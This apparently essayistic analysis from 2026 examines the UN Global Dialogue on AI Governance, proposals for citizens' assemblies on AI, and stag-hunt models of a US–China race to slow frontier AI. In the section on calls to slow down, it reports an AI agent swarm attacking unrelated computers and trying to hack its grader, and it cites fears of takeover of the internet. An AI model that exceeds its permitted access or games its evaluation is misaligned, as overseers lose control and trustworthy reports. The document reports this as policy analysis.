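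Governments also agree less on human rights than the list suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published on EJIL: Talk!, compares delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan mentioned human rights. These omissions do not necessarily signal opposition, but the scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides governments, and they found more agreement on access to AI technology.

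The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs acknowledge differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a UN review in September 2027. The centre argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

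Civil society groups liked the breadth of the event more than their part in it. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complain that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented and that groups had few chances to speak directly with governments. Some of their requests are basic, such as help with visas and two weeks' notice of changes to panels. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) praises the organisers' commitment to inclusion but finds a "glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue is for.

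Even a clear purpose would not give it power over developers. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An assembly could therefore persuade most UN members and still have no effect on the American companies that build many of the leading models.

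### What the Citizens' Track wants

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to give the public a regular place in these meetings. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the organisation behind the Global Assembly on climate change. In October 2025, before the first Dialogue, Davies and Colom (2025) had already argued in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* that citizens' voices could set the Dialogue apart from the many other AI conferences.

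The campaign's central request is for "docking points", fixed moments at which those in charge of a meeting consider the results of public deliberation. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks leaders to commit to them and funders to pay for the deliberation. The group's submission to the UN goes into more detail:

- **Questions:** governments would identify issues that need wider public deliberation and invite communities to discuss them before the 2027 Dialogue.
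- **A place on the agenda:** a transnational assembly would contribute to the agenda beforehand and have time at the meeting, alongside the scientific panel.
- **Feedback:** somebody would track how public input changed the discussions and report back to participants.
- **Review:** affected communities would help to check whether governments keep any commitments they make.

These requests combine agenda-setting with a duty to respond. They do not include decision-making power, which is realistic because the forum has hardly any itself. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next summit in a separate AI series in Geneva the same year.

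The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies, local gatherings that anybody can organise, will contribute to the second Dialogue. CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes plans to write a toolkit for them in October. But in July, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. The campaign then had about nine months to raise money, write materials in many languages, run the assemblies and combine the results.

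Like the UN's earlier consultations on development, open assemblies would also attract the people who already care most about the topic, in this case AI. Five hundred assemblies could show which worries recur in very different places, but not how common those worries are. A transnational assembly of 100 people chosen by lot would be more representative but much smaller. The campaign is sensible to want both, because the local meetings could suggest questions and experiences that the transnational assembly would miss, and the transnational assembly could weigh them with more time and expert help.

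Davies claims that inclusive processes can cut through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock", but his evidence for global deliberation is much too weak to support this. He cites a citizens' assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference, in which 100 people each spent more than 40 hours learning and produced recommendations. This is good evidence that people from many countries can deliberate together, but it doesn't show that governments changed their positions afterwards.

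### Which questions suit an assembly

A government that wants to give an assembly a formal role has to decide which questions to hand over. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Suppose hackers are using a newly released model to break into hospital networks.

| Task | Who should do it | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Set out values in advance | An assembly | How much risk to essential services is acceptable in return for more capable models |
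| Diagnose the incident | Technical experts | Which of the model's abilities the hackers are using |
| Choose an emergency response | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set | Whether to suspend the model, and for how long |
| Review what happened | An assembly | Whether officials kept to the limits and acted for legitimate reasons |

Xiyue gives three reasons for keeping assemblies out of diagnosis. Assemblies meet over weeks or months while an incident may need an answer within hours, their members lack specialised knowledge, and sharing the technical details could itself be dangerous. This does not mean that citizens cannot understand AI. The slow pace of assemblies is an advantage when they are deciding what risks a society should bear.

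The third row is the most useful part of the scheme because it lets officials act quickly while the public knows in advance what they may do. For example, an assembly might say that a regulator may suspend a model for 14 days on its own authority but needs a court's approval to extend the suspension. Limits like these could also protect companies from a government that uses an emergency as a pretext.

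Values and technical facts are harder to separate in practice. People can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept without an estimate of the risk, and whoever provides the estimate strongly influences the decision. Experts on frontier AI disagree widely, so an assembly should hear several estimates and the reasons for them. When the Belgian panel wanted deepfakes moved to a higher risk category, it was judging both how much harm they do and how much that harm matters.

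Limits that an assembly sets in advance may also be unsuitable when something unexpected happens. If 14 days are too short to repair a dangerous model, officials must either release it or break the rule. A partial remedy is to let them exceed the limits if they immediately publish their reasons and face an automatic review. But the reviewers may need secret information about the incident, and the agency under review may control access to it. The reviewers would therefore need independent technical advisers who are allowed to see the full record.

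With the six-month testing rule, for example, an assembly could judge whether greater safety is worth the delay, and experts could say whether six months is long enough for the tests. Officials would enforce the rule, and a later assembly could examine the exceptions they had granted.

### The claim to legitimacy

Supporters of assemblies argue that existing institutions give the public too little say. CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that decisions about AI in the next few years will affect billions of people for decades, yet few of them are open to democratic deliberation internationally. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive or effective government. Voters choose between parties every few years on many issues at once, so it is hard to tell from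 an election result whether people want frontier models tested for six months.

One objection is that assembly members are unelected, so nobody can vote them out, and they return to private life before the consequences of their proposals arrive. The objection is weaker when an assembly only advises, because elected politicians remain responsible for the decision. Michigan's commission draws the district maps itself, but the state constitution sets out its task and judges can overrule it. In 2023, a federal court ordered it to redraw several districts around Detroit. A citizens' body with power over AI releases would need similar limits. The executives who make those decisions now are also unelected, so giving some of their power to citizens chosen by lottery would not make the decisions less democratic.

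The need for experts is a stronger reason to keep some tasks from assemblies than to reject assemblies in general, since legislators also vote on subjects in which they have no training. But running the process does require expertise. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A parliament that cannot check how software summarised thousands of comments has little reason to rely on the summary.

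### Consultation as cover

Consultation can also make a decision look more legitimate without changing it. A government might hold an assembly after settling its policy, then announce only the recommendations that agree with it.

International AI meetings already have some of this problem. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi endorsed multistakeholder participation, and more than 90 countries signed it, including the United States and China. But in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) argue that charities and academics take part without yet having influence over decisions, and that the summits are often closer to trade shows. Many participants may still gain contacts and information, but a company can cite their presence as evidence that it listens.

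Public judgements can be rejected or weakened on their way into law even when leaders have good intentions. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, a panel of 150 people chosen by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020. Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government weakened others. The members gave the government's use of their work an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. The convention did influence a climate law, and an elected government is entitled to reject proposals. The damage came largely from Macron promising more than he was willing to do.

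Giving an assembly more power therefore makes it harder for officials to use as cover, but it also makes the unelected participants' lack of accountability more serious. A duty to respond is a reasonable compromise for most questions about AI. Before the assembly begins, officials would name the decision that is still open and say who will make it and when. Afterwards they would answer every recommendation by a fixed date, and an independent body would check a year later whether they had done what they said they would.

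Participants at the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a session held straight after the Geneva meeting, asked for a modest version of this, with more transparency about how the Dialogue's agenda and inputs are developed. The next co-chairs could provide it without a new treaty by publishing each public recommendation next to the text that governments eventually agree on, with a note on what happened to the recommendation. A government could still reject everything the public proposed, but readers could check any claim that the consultation supported its position.

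## Whether shared goals can slow a race

Rivals can agree on a goal and still not act on it, because each may fear that the others won't. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that frontier AI was improving too fast. The race continued despite their agreement, and neither the US nor the Chinese government offered to slow down first.

### The calls to slow down

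The call that drew the most attention came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

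1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The US government might have to waive antitrust law for this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).
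3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He did not want to halt training, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Altman promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, as Das reports in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

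The US and Chinese governments were much less receptive. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and to stop pretending they needed permission. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) adds that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because Amodei also wanted the US to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

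On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that none of these four layers limits how fast companies may improve their models. By November, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but there was still no agreement on pace.

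### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that AI company executives cannot simply agree to slow down because their race is part of a larger one between countries. American companies and officials resist binding rules on the grounds that China would win, and so use that rivalry to justify the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang think both races, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma, are closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. The hunters all prefer the stag and settle for a hare only when they lose faith in the others. In the AI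 race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

If they are right, a slowdown requires each side to be assured that the others are slowing down too, but it doesn't require a world authority to impose it. That assurance depends on verification by someone all sides trust. Evaluators inside the companies could do this, but the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less.

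Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments. Patel and Wilson (2025) had already made a case for a global assembly on AI in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, when organisers were setting up a global assembly that would work on climate change first.

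### The argument in numbers

Suppose that two governments each choose whether to pace or race, and that the outcomes are worth this much to the one choosing:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt because a government does better to pace if it expects its rival to pace (4 against 3) and to race if it expects its rival to race (2 against 0). If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. A government can prefer a joint slowdown to every other outcome and still race because it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to pace.

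If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would still prefer pacing together (4 each) to racing together (2 each). Even complete confidence that the rival will pace would not give a government a reason to pace, because it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

Promises are weak evidence in both games. In the stag hunt, a government that has decided to race still wants its rival to pace, since it would then get 3 instead of 2, so it will promise to pace regardless of what it intends. This is a good reason to want a witness who belongs to neither side.

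How much a witness helps depends on how often it is right. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race, and a witness that is right 80% of the time reports that the rival is pacing. The government should now put the chance that its rival is pacing at 80%, which is enough. If the witness is right only 60% of the time, that chance rises only to 60%, which is too low.

Fast detection can change the payoffs as well as reassure each side. Suppose racing alone yields 5, but the rival discovers the cheating halfway through and joins the race. The cheater gets 5 for half the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 from pacing together. The rival averages 1 instead of 0. The game is again a stag hunt, with the same threshold of two-thirds.

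*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the same effect through the chance of winning. It sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose that winning the race is worth 2 and losing it is worth 0. If rivals detect cheating at once, the first to cheat may have only a 50% chance of winning, so any risk of catastrophe makes keeping the agreement the better choice. If slow detection raises that chance to 90%, keeping the agreement is better only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 44%.

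### Which game the rivals think they are in

All of this depends on what the parties believe the outcomes are worth, and a small change in beliefs can reverse the advice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which also treats the race as a problem of trust, gives an example in which the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. The US thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the US holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. In this case the US should build. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% confident that China won't build superintelligence, which is far above two-thirds.

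*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds four possible situations, depending on how large the gap between the two countries is and how bad they think losing control of AI would be. The names below for the second and third situations come from The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, which applies the model to Amodei's essay. The last column follows from the model, though the paper does not discuss assemblies.

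| Situation | What the countries do | What a trusted witness could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Very little |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears the other will race | The missing assurance |
| Subversion | The leader would pause, but the country behind races to catch up | Little, unless the country behind comes to fear losing control |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe | Nothing, unless those fears change |

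Landemore and Tang's proposal fits only the Trust row as it stands.

Trump's statements point to a different row. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as Business Standard reports in *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Someone who believes that, and also believes that the winner takes everything, should race whatever China does. Politicians don't always say what they believe, and Trump's government later approved the accord and the hotline. But neither required the US to give up any of its lead. Neither did the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, which The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites as a precedent.

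The Chinese leadership's beliefs are harder to determine. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts an American quest for "the singularity" with a Chinese policy of putting specialised AI to practical use. If that policy reflects what Chinese leaders believe, they are less tempted to race for superintelligence than the US government fears. However, a government that doubts superintelligence is coming also has little reason to make sacrifices for a slowdown. Di's essay is one scholar's view from 2025, and Chinese policy may have changed since.

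The value of winning is also in dispute. Marcus argued in *The core misconception that is driving American AI policy* (December 2025) that neither country could shut the other out of the market, any more than Coke could eliminate Pepsi. If so, a country would gain less by racing while the other held back. But if AI now builds its own successors, a lead of a few months might grow, which would make winning worth more. It would also raise the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

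Amodei's plan assumes less trust than a stag hunt requires. As the campaign group Eumans points out in Eunews, he wants companies in democratic countries to slow down by no more than America's lead over China, and he wants to widen that lead. Marcus put the lead at a few months at most. If that is still about right, slowing down within it would gain months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Chip controls might widen the lead, since the US already has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. But in the four-situation model, according to The New Indian Express, the country behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

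The stag hunt describes the companies better than the governments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, said that colleagues shared his fears but had come to accept the race as a given, like hunters who have lost faith in one another. Some companies have also made sacrifices. Anthropic let the evaluators in, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Their motives may be mixed. Sacks pointed to the companies' legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the head of the leading company set everyone's pace.

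An assembly might therefore have to change beliefs before it could offer assurance. If Americans and Chinese reached a shared understanding of the dangers through deliberation, both governments might come to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they do now. Such a change seems possible, at least in the US, where most people think AI is moving too fast, although most also want to stay ahead of China.

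### An assembly cannot inspect or enforce

Citizens chosen by lot cannot tell from a visit whether a company is training a more dangerous model, and satellite images cannot show it either. According to the New Indian Express, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and later US–Soviet agreements capped missiles, which can be counted by satellite. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

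Verification therefore has to take place inside the companies, and the assembly's report can be no more accurate than the evaluators' findings. An assembly could give people a reason to believe those findings. It could choose the evaluators from several countries, question them in public and decide which risks count as unacceptable. That decision is badly needed. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Without a definition of the agreed pace, nobody can report that a rival is keeping to it.

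A rule requiring six months of outside testing before release would be easier to check than a general limit on how fast companies develop AI, because releases are public. It would not cover models that companies use only internally, including the ones that worry Amodei most, those that help build the next generation. Checking those models would still require evaluators on site at the companies.

The lack of enforcement powers could make cooperation fail in a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters less in a stag hunt, where the main penalty for defecting is that the others may stop cooperating. The penalties Landemore has suggested, such as losing access to preferential deals on chips, would also do little to deter the US, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

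### Governments that refuse and citizens who cannot speak

Governments can ignore an assembly's conclusions, just as they can ignore those of the UN Global Dialogue on AI. They can also stop their citizens from taking part. The Global Assembly's hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to recruit people for an assembly on climate change, and the pace of AI is a more sensitive subject because it concerns national security.

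If Chinese members seem to repeat official positions, Washington will not trust the assembly. But if organisers leave China out or recruit only Chinese people living abroad, Beijing will dismiss it as a Western project. Secret ballots could hide how members vote, but not what they say in a small group, and most of the value of deliberation comes from what people say.

A monitor that both the US and Chinese governments trust also doesn't have to be democratic. Each could accept a technical body that included its own inspectors, which is probably easier to negotiate than a free assembly with Chinese members. But inspectors could only report whether a company was keeping to a limit. An assembly would have a better claim to set the limit, and it would give people outside the two countries, who have almost no influence on the race, a say in that decision.

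### Whether an assembly could act in time

If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, an assembly may arrive too late. The Global Assembly deliberated for 11 weeks, and that was after finding candidates in 49 countries. Landemore anticipated this problem in her August 2026 essay on a global constitution for AI. She would have preferred several years of meetings in person, but proposed starting with whatever is quickest and replacing it as time allows:

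1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. Several models turn the answers into an interim draft within months, showing where regions differ.
2. People deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, which can ratify, amend or replace the text.

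If time runs out early, the world will at least have a draft. The first stage is technically realistic, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She defends the draft by comparing it to early democratic constitutions, which excluded women but which later generations corrected rather than discarded.

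That defence works for a constitution, which can gain authority over decades. It works less well for the witness that she and Tang proposed a month later. The witness has to be independent of the AI companies, but the quick first stage depends on them, so the version that could be ready in time is the least able to reassure a rival. A witness would also have to report repeatedly as new models appear, which a single consultation cannot do.

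An existing citizens' assembly could start sooner than a new one. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) is an expert group with money to commission deliberation on AI from existing citizens' bodies. Members who had already learned the basics could hear evaluators' reports as they came in. They could also agree in advance, as Xiyue suggests, on what officials may do in an emergency without waiting for a meeting. But there are few permanent assemblies, and most belong to a single city or region.

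Slowing down would make time for deliberation, as Amodei says. Eumans replies that the public should help write the rules from the start, not just be consulted in the time a company gains by slowing down. The Korea Times proposes slowing development first and using the time to build the means of verification. If a global assembly takes a year to set up, the first slowdown will have to happen without one. The companies could begin it themselves, within the lead they have, but they would need the governments' trust to make it last.
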